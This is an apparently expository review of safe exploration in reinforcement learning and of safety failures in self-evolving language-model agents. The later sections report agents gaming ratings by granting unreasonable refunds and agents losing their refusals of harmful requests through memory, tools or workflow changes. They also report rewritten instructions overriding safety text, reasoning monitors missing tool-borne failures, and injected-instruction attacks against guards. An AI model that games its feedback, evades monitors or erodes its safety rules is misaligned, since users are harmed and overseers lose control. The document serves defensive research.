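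Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) that no method can keep every visited state safe without prior knowledge, because an untried action may be harmful even if all similar actions are harmless. Methods for safe exploration differ mainly in the prior knowledge they assume.

### Moves that can be undone

Many exploration methods assume that a system can always get from any state to any other, so every mistake is eventually reversible. A crashed helicopter shows why this assumption fails for physical machines. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned it into a requirement. If an operator recalls the system at a random time T, it must be able to get home with at least a chosen probability δ:

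Pr[ the return policy reaches home from s_T ] ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the system's uncertainty about its surroundings. A single return policy has to be good enough across all the possibilities, because the real one is unknown.

Averaging the possibilities before planning gives the wrong answer. Suppose the robot can enter a yard through a gate, and there is a 50% chance that the gate never opens from the inside. If the robot enters, it has a 50% chance of being trapped for good. A planner that uses the average treats each attempt to leave as a separate coin toss, so it calculates that the robot will get out if it keeps trying.

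It is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has the required chance of return, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It subtracts a correction for every uncertain move, which makes the system more cautious than necessary.

In a test, a simulated rover used the method to explore a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell.

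| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much. More caution reduced learning only among the rovers that could get home. All four results come from one stretch of terrain. Planning each step at the 98% level took about 6 seconds instead of 1.6.

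Requiring that the robot always be able to return protects the robot better than it protects people. The delivery robot can always drive back from the shortcut, so every trip passes the test, but driving back doesn't undo a collision. The designer would have to treat a collision as a state the robot can't return from, and the robot would then need to identify which moves could lead to one.

### Expanding a safe set

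Another approach starts from a few actions known to be safe and assumes that similar actions have similar results. Its best-known version, SafeOpt (2015), uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested action from measurements of similar actions. Each prediction has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger where there are fewer data.

Let r(x) be a measure of safety that must stay at or above a threshold h. The model gives a cautious estimate, the lower confidence bound:

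l(x) = μ(x) − √β · σ(x)

where β sets the level of caution. SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, adds a new point x to the safe set if some point x′ already in the set satisfies

l(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between the points, and L is the most that r can change per unit of distance.

Suppose the managers want to know how fast the robot can safely drive on the shortcut. On a closed stretch of the path, it brakes for a foam dummy that appears 4 metres ahead, and r is the gap left when it stops. The gap must be at least h = 1 metre. The engineers know that 1 m/s is safe and that going 1 m/s faster reduces the gap by at most L = 2.5 metres. The robot isn't given the true formula for the gap, r = 4 − 0.5v − 0.5v², where v is its speed. By this formula, the fastest safe speed is 2 m/s.

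1. At 1 m/s the robot measures a gap of 3 metres, with a margin of error of 0.2, so l = 2.8. A higher speed v is safe if 2.8 − 2.5(v − 1) ≥ 1, which allows speeds up to 1.72 m/s.
2. At 1.7 m/s it measures a gap of 1.7 metres, so l = 1.5 and the limit rises to 1.9 m/s.
3. At 1.9 m/s the gap is about 1.25 metres, so l = 1.05 and the limit rises only to 1.92 m/s. Repeated tests at 1.9 m/s reduce the margin to 0.05, which raises the limit to 1.98 m/s.

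The robot gets close to the fastest safe speed without ever testing an unsafe one. The gap suits this method because every test gives a graded measurement. Near misses are harder to use because each trip records only a 0 or a 1, so the robot would again need hundreds of trips.

At each step, SafeOpt tests the most uncertain of the safe points that might either enlarge the safe set ("expanders") or be the best option ("maximisers"). *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used a modified version to tune the controller of a small drone. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applied the approach to the settings of a communication network, where an expander might be a setting with poorer coverage in some region.

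A mobile robot also needs a safe path to each test and a safe path back, and SafeMDP adds both conditions. Turchetta and colleagues tested it on a simulated rover in a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, where climbing a slope steeper than 30 degrees could damage the vehicle. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. It quickly got stuck when they removed the return condition, and it drove over the edge of a crater when they removed the safety threshold. A version that ignored expanders stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

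The experiment used a much smaller, less cautious value of β than the proof requires. The theorem sets β to 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where B bounds how irregular the safety function is, γ measures how much can be learned from the data, t is the number of measurements and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Even with B = 0 and γ = 1, β would be about 240,000 after 525 measurements at δ = 5%. Turchetta and colleagues set it to 2. They explain that guaranteeing safety over a whole run leads to conservative behaviour, so they aimed for safety at each iteration instead. The rover's clean record is evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

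### Taking over near danger

A recovery controller lets the learned policy act freely until continuing could make a safe return impossible. Engineers must already have a simple backup policy that works. For the delivery robot, the backup could be braking to a stop. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 3 metres to stop, so it must start braking when a person is 4 metres ahead to stay at least 1 metre away.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, apply this idea to systems whose movements are partly unknown. They assume a backup controller and a "control invariant set", a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, their program does the following:

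1. It predicts the next state if the learned policy acts once.
2. It predicts the states that follow if the backup controller then takes over for N steps.
3. It draws a region around each prediction that should contain the true state with probability 1 − ε.
4. It allows the learned action only if all the regions avoid danger and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

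The system learns its Gaussian process models from data while it operates, like the shields that learn probabilities. The models provide the uncertainty regions by direct calculation. Checking an action by simulation would take far longer. To show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, the program would need about 460,000 simulated runs without a failure. (The paper prints 46,000, but the formula it cites gives ten times as many.)

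The table compares the method with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and with PPO using a self-adjusting multiplier. It shows average reward and the probability of staying safe at the end of training, over five training runs.

| Task | Recovery controller: reward / safe | CPO: reward / safe | PPO with multiplier: reward / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving | 30.7 / 100% | 152.0 / 98.0% | 171.0 / 81.1% |
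| Drive up a mountain | 91.3 / 100% | −30.4 / 99.5% | 73.2 / 88.4% |
| Avoid an obstacle (harder version) | 22.9 / 100% | 15.3 / 93.9% | 34.2 / 0% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 / 100% | 22.9 / 97.4% | 22.9 / 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 97.6% | 624 / 0% |

The recovery controller was the only one of the three methods that was always safe. Staying safe did not reduce its reward on the road task, but reduced it by about four-fifths on the moving-pole task. The recovery controller also had an advantage in the comparison, because it was the only method with a backup policy.

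The perfect safety figures exclude early training, when the models were still inaccurate and violations occurred. The learned policies also remained unsafe without the recovery controller. On the hopping robot, this controller took over at every step, so the robot stayed safe without ever using its learned policy, and its score of 1,000 was just the reward for staying upright.

Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method's performance depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region it can protect. For the hopping robot, they designed the backup using the simulator's own equations of motion. Engineers without such equations may struggle to provide a backup, even though the method is meant for unknown systems.

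### Penalties before any harm

With an ordinary penalty, the delivery robot learns to avoid near misses only after having some. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) proposes MASE, which penalises a system for reaching a state where it cannot identify any action as safe with confidence. MASE assumes that the system can always make an emergency stop and start again from a safe state.

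For each action, MASE estimates the cost μ and a margin of error Γ that is large enough to contain the true cost with high probability. The system may take only actions with μ + Γ ≤ b, where b is the current limit. If the next state offers no such action, the system makes an emergency stop. The action that led there then receives a reward of

−c / (smallest Γ among the available actions)

With c = 1, the penalty is 2 if the smallest margin is 0.5, and 20 if it is 0.05. A system that knows little will often stop unnecessarily, so the penalty should be small at first. As the margins shrink, MASE recalculates the penalties in its stored experience.

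In two Safety Gym tasks, over five random seeds, MASE met its cost limit in every episode. CPO and an ordinary multiplier method violated the limit both during and after training. MASE's final reward was lower than theirs. Wachi and colleagues think that frequent emergency stops kept it from exploring.

The safety result is weaker than it sounds. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit was a total cost of 20 per episode. MASE never counts the possible cost of a step as more than 1, so it allows every action while at least 1 remains before the limit. The robot could therefore take most of its 20 permitted unsafe steps without restriction. A stop in a simulator also takes no effort to recover from, while on the work site somebody might have to collect the robot.

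### Looking for information within a safe set

SafeOpt works well for a controller with a few settings, but neural networks have far too many weights to map in this way. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, avoid listing the safe policies. Their system learns a model of how the environment responds to its actions and keeps track of which other models also fit the data. It then searches for a policy that solves

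maximise the expected uncertainty along the run, subject to V_c(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible model f

The system therefore explores where it has the most to learn, as long as even the most pessimistic model predicts an acceptable cost. After a set number of episodes, it switches to maximising the ordinary reward under the same constraint.

The delivery robot can use the same principle with almost no prior knowledge, because its limit applies to the average number of near misses per delivery. Before it has any data, the shortcut's near-miss rate could be as high as 100%, but the robot would still stay within its limit of 0.01 near misses per delivery if it took the shortcut on 1% of deliveries. If the limit were zero near misses, it could not try the shortcut at all. After 20 shortcut trips without a near miss, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the shortcut's near-miss rate is about 14%, so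 the robot can take the shortcut on 0.01/0.14, or about 7%, of deliveries. If it continued to have no near misses, it would complete 299 shortcut trips after about 1,600 deliveries, instead of 29,900 at a constant 1%. Recalculating the bound after every trip weakens the 95% confidence, so a careful designer would use a higher bound.

In their first test of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on two balancing tasks. ActSafe had no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on its average model did. However, ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

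Gaussian processes don't scale well to camera images, so for those tasks As and colleagues trained several neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. ActSafe violated the limits much less than the other methods. On three tasks with sparse rewards, it far outperformed a system that pursued only the reward, and violated the limit only once, in one of the tasks. But it began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety did not count. As and colleagues compare this to practice under supervision and note that it was less than 5% of the data, but on a work site somebody would still have to make those steps safe.

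Networks that learn from the same data can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then hides the error. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, requiring a policy to satisfy the constraints in each of a finite set of sampled models. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the system stays safe throughout learning with high probability. They also tested the method on real robots, which makes this one of the stronger results in this line of work. The guarantee still depends on the samples covering what the real system might do.

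### Advice and intervention by people

People can supply knowledge that the robot lacks. The robot can ask for advice when it is uncertain, or a supervisor can step in without being asked. Relying on the robot to ask takes less of the supervisor's time, but it doesn't help when the robot is confident and wrong. For example, a robot that has crossed the path 20 times without a near miss may not ask before crossing again.

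A supervisor who watches constantly may still react too late. In the braking example, the automatic brakes respond in half a second, and the robot can safely drive at up to 2 m/s. If a supervisor with a remote stop button takes 2 seconds to respond, the gap becomes 4 − 2v − 0.5v², and the fastest safe speed drops to about 1.16 m/s. For a Mars rover, Moldovan and Abbeel give a communication delay of 16.6 minutes, in which the rover could travel about 20 metres. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that methods that ration human attention reduce the work of supervision but don't ensure that help arrives before danger.

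Interventions are also useful training data if the system records them correctly. Zhou and colleagues warn against recording an emergency stop as a successful demonstration. If the records leave interventions out, a robot that people keep rescuing can appear safe on its own. Human guidance can be uncertain or poor, so a correction isn't always the best action to copy.

### No safe start or wrong assumptions

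Most of these methods need a safe starting point. For SafeMDP, this can be as little as a single safe state with an action that leads back to it, such as standing still. As and colleagues suggest finding safe starting policies in a simulator or from recorded demonstrations, though either source may differ from the real site. There is no reason to expect a neural network with random initial weights to act safely.

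Wrong assumptions about smoothness are harder to notice. If the engineers in the braking example set L to 1 instead of 2.5, the rule would allow speeds up to 2.8 m/s after the first test at 1 m/s, and at 2.8 m/s the robot would hit the dummy. If they cautiously set L to 20, the rule would allow only 1.09 m/s, so a robot whose speed changes in steps of 0.1 m/s could never test a speed above 1 m/s.

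Engineers can at least calculate L from the brakes and the reaction time. SafeOpt's confidence intervals also depend on a more abstract measure of smoothness, the RKHS norm, which is small for functions that vary gently and large for irregular ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that an incorrect bound on this norm can easily lead to safety violations, while a very cautious one can leave the algorithm stuck. Engineers cannot tune the bound through trial runs, because those runs would already have to be safe. Turchetta and colleagues tuned their model to get safe and useful exploration on the Mars map, but a real rover could not do this in advance.

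According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody can currently derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge, so engineers cannot ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. The paper presents an alternative, LoSBO, whose safety depends on a known L and a limit on measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately erring on the high side. In tests, its algorithm was safer and performed better than SafeOpt, and it safely tuned a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that balances a rod. The estimate has a statistical guarantee, but any such guarantee depends on assumptions about places the system hasn't visited.

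SafeMDP assumes that each move has a known, certain result, so it does not cover a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends goal-driven safe exploration to environments where moves have random results, and its method was tested in simulation and on hardware.

### A better option out of reach

A system that expands its safe set step by step can't cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one on the other side. Suppose the path is quiet at 5 a.m. and 2 p.m. but busy from 7 to 11 a.m. If the robot begins at 5 a.m. and tries later and later hours, it stops before 7 and never learns that the afternoon is quiet. The proofs for SafeMDP and ActSafe therefore guarantee a good result only within the region the system can safely reach. The simplest remedy is a second starting point. A manager who knows that 2 p.m. is quiet can tell the robot, which then explores from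 both times.

A search can also stop expanding too early, while there are still safe options to find. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes how this happens to a system that looks only for information about the best option. Once its estimates place that option well inside the safe set, it stops testing the edge, even if a better one lies beyond. A system that only explores concentrates its tests on the edge and neglects the inside. The paper's algorithm switches between seeking information about the best option and expanding the safe set.

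### When the environment changes

A safe set applies to the conditions in which the system collected its data. If ice halves the robot's braking power, the gap becomes 4 − 0.5v − v², and the fastest safe speed drops from 2 to 1.5 m/s. The robot would now hit the dummy at 1.9 m/s, a speed it had correctly classified as safe before the ice.

SafeMDP can't correct this, because it keeps the tightest bounds it has calculated for each point, so its safe set never shrinks. Keeping old bounds makes sense only if the safety function stays the same. A designer could instead give old measurements less weight over time, so that uncertainty grows and the safe set shrinks unless new data support it. The robot would then have to keep repeating its tests, even in years without ice.

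Zhou and colleagues recommend checking cost estimates, uncertainty bounds and return paths against current conditions before the system explores further. The safe region may need to shrink, and exploration must pause if no trial has enough evidence of safety. In the braking example, the robot could return to 1 m/s, which leaves a gap of 2.5 metres even on ice, and expand the safe region again from there. But it needs to detect the ice before it brakes for a person, and the starting point may not be safe after every change.

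### Slow learning and known dangers

Caution can also keep a system ignorant for a long time, because it must be confident that an action is safe before trying it, and it needs data to gain that confidence. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues for this reason that learning a model and enlarging the safe zone are not separate tasks. Choosing the most informative safe tests, as SafeOpt and ActSafe do, speeds up the process. A simulator or supervised practice can provide a larger starting region, but this requires trusting the simulator or the supervisor.

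Computation also slows learning, because the computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Goodall and Belardinelli use approximations to reduce this time, but they expect difficulties for systems with more than about 20 state variables. Neural networks can handle larger problems, although their estimates of uncertainty have weaker guarantees.

Exploring less does not make a system safe if it already prefers a dangerous action. Under its original reward, the delivery robot prefers the shortcut. If it picks a route at random on 10% of deliveries, it takes the shortcut on 95% of all deliveries. If an engineer turns exploration off, it takes the shortcut every time, and at p = 0.05 its near misses rise slightly, from 4.75 to 5 per 100 deliveries. A limit that covers only uncertain actions has no effect here, because the robot is no longer uncertain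 about which route to take. Stopping it requires a penalty in its objective or a rule that blocks the shortcut.

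## Agents that adapt through memory, tools and self-training

A penalty in the training objective works by changing a policy's weights. Agents built on language models can also change their behaviour by writing notes, saving procedures, building tools or rewriting their own instructions, and the penalty has no effect on these changes. For example, a delivery robot trained with a well-chosen penalty for driving on the footpath can still drive there after reading "shortcut clear" in its own log.

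Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one step of such a change as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which its parts run). τ is the record of what the agent did on a task, r is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that turns these into an updated agent, θ′. Designers choose f to make the agent more successful at later tasks, but the formula doesn't require θ′ to be as safe as θ. Shao and colleagues call self-made changes that lead to unintended harm "misevolution", and they looked for it in all four components.

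### Safety lost through ordinary work

Their most striking result came from a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without a memory and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt, while the share for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the drop in refusals may come from having coding advice of any kind in the prompt, because the comparison agent had no memory at all.

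A second experiment used 40 constructed cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history in which a habit had earned good feedback, followed by a request where the same habit would do harm. In one case, a medical agent that had succeeded by reassuring users advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the habit against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time. None of the models did so without the memory. The researchers designed the cases to provoke this failure, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use.

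They also followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Models that retrained themselves on coding tasks of their own making became less safe more gradually, over 200 training steps. Regular safety tests can catch a slow decline, but a single misleading success can change the behaviour of an agent with a memory soon after it passes a test.

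Self-training had this effect even when the data contained nothing harmful. One computer-use agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it retrained itself, but did neither afterwards. This resembles the forgetting in robot policies, except that the agent had not been asked to learn anything that conflicted with caution.

Changes to the workflow reduced safety in a less obvious way. An optimiser improved a coding agent by having it write three answers and combine them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

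Agents carried flaws from one task to the next by reusing tools they had written. The test used 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive and then reuse it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks.

### What retraining and reminders restored

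The most direct way to preserve a limit learned in training is to repeat the safety training after each update. When Shao and colleagues tried this on a model that had trained itself, the share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Repeating the training also takes time and computing power, which would add up quickly for a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does.

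For memory and workflow, they added a sentence or two to the prompt. They instructed the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and instructed the combining step to pay attention to safety.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memory: harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
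| Constructed cases: harmful choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Coding agent with new workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Coding agent with new workflow: harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The reminders recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of what the agents had lost. They add almost no overhead, so there's little reason to leave them out, but an agent that refuses two-thirds of harmful requests is still much less safe than it was when it refused nearly all of them.

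### The same agent with and without evolution

An agent that fails after months of use might have failed on its first day too. To check whether adaptation caused a failure, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of agents on the same tasks, one that can change itself and one that can't. The agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files including emails, calendars, health records and finances. The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. In the first five tasks of each sequence, the adaptive agent can update either its instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switch off updates and use the other five tasks to test whether it behaves safely.

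Each agent received feedback on whether it had completed a task but never saw its safety score. One agent learned to write tools that combined records quickly, including one that hid private details only when the caller asked for it. That tool was useful for the original task but unsafe when an outsider later made a request.

Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Across 720 safety tests, the evolving agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their unchanging partners. The evolving agents also had safety failures in 43.9% of tests, while their partners had none.

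The second comparison exaggerates the difference. A program rewrote each test up to five times, searching for a version on which the evolving agent failed and its partner stayed safe, so the zero is largely a result of that search. A fairer comparison counts every version the program tried. The evolving agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their partners in 833 (24%). The tests were still written to provoke failures in the evolving agent, so these figures don't measure how common such failures are in use. They do show that evolution can cause failures and that many failures occur without it.

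Changing tools was riskiest, with failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. In some of the failures after instructions were changed, a new rule beginning with "always" overrode the original safety instructions.

The researchers also tried to catch failures by monitoring the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 writes before it acts. A classifier looked for suspicious patterns, such as a private detail that stays in the plan, and a second language model checked whether the risk remained at the end. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

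At these rates, most of the monitor's alarms would probably be false in normal use, where harmful outputs are presumably much rarer. If 10 outputs in 1,000 were harmful, the monitor would catch about 7 and raise about 96 false alarms. It also caught only 54.8% of the failures that came from tools, compared with about 90% of those that came from instructions and memory. When the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look entirely harmless.

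### Checks on what an agent remembers

Many agents remember the strategies that worked. According to *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the usual rule is to keep a strategy if its task reward exceeds a threshold, with no condition on safety. If a delivery robot takes a shortcut and has a near miss but completes the delivery, the delivery still counts as a success, so the rule keeps the shortcut as a good strategy.

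Their own system, TAME, gives each memory a usefulness score Q between 0 and 1 and updates it after every use:

Q ← Q + αc(r − Q)

r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, c is a language model's estimate of how much the memory contributed, and α is a learning rate, which they set to 0.2. A new memory starts at 0.5. If the robot's shortcut strategy gets full credit for five deliveries in a row, its score rises to 0.84, however many near misses there were. TAME's protection against this is a written note on possible risks, which it attaches to each memory when it is stored and shows to the agent along with the memory.

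Cheng and colleagues let agents learn from harmless problems in science, mathematics, programming and tool use, then measured how often they met standards such as safety, privacy and truthfulness. With GPT-5.2 and an ordinary memory, the score for tool use fell from 75.8% to 58.1%. With TAME it fell from 76.2% to 72.8%, and with an external safety guard it stayed at 73.5%. On programming with the smaller Qwen3-32B, the score ended at 52.2% with TAME and 76.9% with the guard. The risk notes may contribute little, since removing them in the science tests lowered the score by 0.7 percentage points after the first set of problems and not at all after the second.

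An agent can also remember misleading feedback. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models memories that mixed sound entries with misleading ones, such as reports that coffee had cured somebody's headache. Over three rounds, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, and each answer went into the memory. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses in the third round.

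| Safeguard | Giving advice | Carrying out office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| Safety instructions | 69.6% | 87.0% |
| A tool for correcting memories | 49.9% | 81.9% |

Letting the agent correct its memory helped more than telling it to be careful, but agents that gave advice could also search the web, which may explain some of their improvement. On the office tasks, memory was probably not the main problem. Without biased feedback, Qwen3-32B was unsafe in 89.2% of third-round tasks with or without a memory, so correcting the memory could hardly have made it safe.

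A stricter approach checks each entry before storing it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save whole procedures, called skills, in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends local settings, including passwords, to an outside address, and tells the agent to save the script as the standard set-up. Weeks later, somebody asks for the standard set-up, and the agent leaks the passwords again even though the new request is harmless.

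This kind of harm occurs only if the agent saves an unsafe skill, retrieves it later and follows it. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences that included malicious tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session and 15 caused harm there.

Their safeguard, SafeEvolve, acts at two of these steps. When the agent writes a skill, a critic looks for unsafe passages, and a second component can delete or narrow them but can't add text. When the agent looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk and retires skills that have been involved in harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. The table gives results in the new session for one agent, OpenClaw, with two learning methods.

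| Safeguard | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw (rule-based checks) | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm but also completed the fewest tasks. Each row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve had just one fewer harmful task than SecureClaw, which completed 29 more tasks. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that it kept unsafe skills from being retrieved. This could matter more over a longer period than three tasks in a new session.

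A simple check on the robot's memory writes could require more than "shortcut clear". Each entry would include the number of trips, the time of day, the number of near misses and the upper bound on the near-miss rate, which is still about 15% after nineteen clean trips. Such an entry is much less likely to mislead the robot on its twentieth trip.

### Rules checked before each action

Rule layers are the easiest limit to carry over to agents that change without retraining. If a bad entry in an agent's memory leads it to try to send money to a stranger, a rule on transfers can block the payment even if no one has found the entry.

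*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing safety rules for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One example rule is triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and asks the user to confirm if so. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is the weakest response, because it leaves the decision to the model that made the mistake.

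Researchers tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules in place, a simulated car obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. For a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 of 364 risky programs, or 91%. Acting as the user, the researchers then judged 58 of these harmless and let them run. Detection varied by type of risk, and the rules caught only 3 of 25 programs in a category of subtle information leaks.

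Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model did less well. They flagged 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards, and kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios.

Some rules concern the order of actions. A shop's agent may look up an order, but only after it has confirmed who the customer is. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such rules. It keeps a record of every tool call and works as follows:

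1. The model begins to write its next call.
2. The program adds the proposed call to the record and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. A solver checks whether the extended record still satisfies the rules.
4. If it doesn't, the program makes the model write a different call, and repeats this up to a set number of times.

On simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, agents using open models followed the rules in 37.8% of cases without a guard, 73.8% with a language model as guard, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. With Agent-C, compliance also rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models completed more tasks as well, and Claude's completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Part of this gain arose because a task counted as completed only if the agent had followed the rules.

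The scores of 100% confirm that the program works, but they don't show that the formal rules match what the shop wanted. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) counts violations only in agents without a guard, since an agent can't commit any if its guard rejects every forbidden call.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes furthest in checking the program itself. Engineers write the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a proof shows that the checking procedure agrees with the formal meaning of the rules. Agents using five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. In a separate test, the guard reduced the success rate of attacks that planted instructions in the agent's input from 57.9% to 5.9%. The remaining attacks presumably used calls that the policy allowed. Agents using four of the five models completed more tasks when a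 refusal included the rule they had broken.

As with shields, the facts that a rule refers to can still be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) compares three rules for an office assistant:

- Send nothing after the user has revoked access.
- Keep transfers to any one person below a daily limit.
- Never email personal information to an unapproved address.

A program can enforce the first two rules from its records. With a daily limit of 100, for example, it would allow two transfers of 40 to the same person and block a third transfer of 40. Enforcing the last rule requires deciding whether a text contains personal information. Another language model usually does this, and it can miss some of these texts just as the robot's detector can miss people.

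Language models also help turn written policies into code. According to *NOMOS* (2026), one earlier system, VeriGuard, proves properties of its policy code but relies on a language model to match the agent's data to the rule's inputs at each check. Another system tests its generated code on examples written by a language model, so the tests provide assurance only for those examples.

### New tools and rewritten rules

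Agent-C assumes a fixed set of tools, and a self-evolving agent breaks this assumption as soon as it writes a new tool. Suppose a rule requires the agent to identify the customer before it calls the tool "get order details". If the agent writes a tool that reads the order database directly, the rule doesn't cover it, because the rule mentions only the old tool. Similarly, a robot could save a routine called "fast delivery" that includes the shortcut, and a rule that checks for the command "take shortcut" would miss it.

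The simplest remedy is to block every tool that isn't on an approved list, but the agent then loses much of what it could gain by building tools. Alternatively, engineers can attach the rule to the thing it protects. They can check every access to the order database, or check the robot's position whenever it is about to enter the footpath. Both checks cover old and new tools.

Language models have been poor at deciding which tools to approve. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects and offered the 371 resulting versions to agents as possible tools. The most careful of six models rejected only 7.28% of them. When the prompt told the agents to assess the project's safety first, that model rejected 69.0%, and another model's rejection rate rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. An agent that rejects 69% of malicious tools would still have about an even chance of adopting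 at least one of any two it meets, assuming its decisions are independent. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning the code of each new tool automatically and having a second model check the tool again before each reuse in a new setting, but they did not test either step.

Agents can also write their own rules. *MetaAct* (2026) describes an agent that turns its past failures into checks on future actions and tests each new check by replaying earlier runs. The checks follow six templates, one of which blocks an action the agent has just tried without effect. An agent that writes its own rules can update them as it changes, unlike one with a fixed list.

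They mostly prevent wasted effort, though, and they come from the same kind of feedback that taught other agents to give refunds to get good ratings. An agent that could rewrite its safety rules in the same way might learn to remove the ones that hinder it. In *SEABENCH*, instructions overrode the original safety text, which suggests keeping safety rules outside the files an agent can edit and letting it add restrictions but not remove them.

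### A cost budget for agents that adapt in context

Some reinforcement learning agents also adapt without changing their weights. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many related tasks, with its full history of actions, rewards and costs as input. On a new task, the network's behaviour changes as that history grows. Training can teach it to respect a cost limit, but after training nothing checks each action against the remaining budget.

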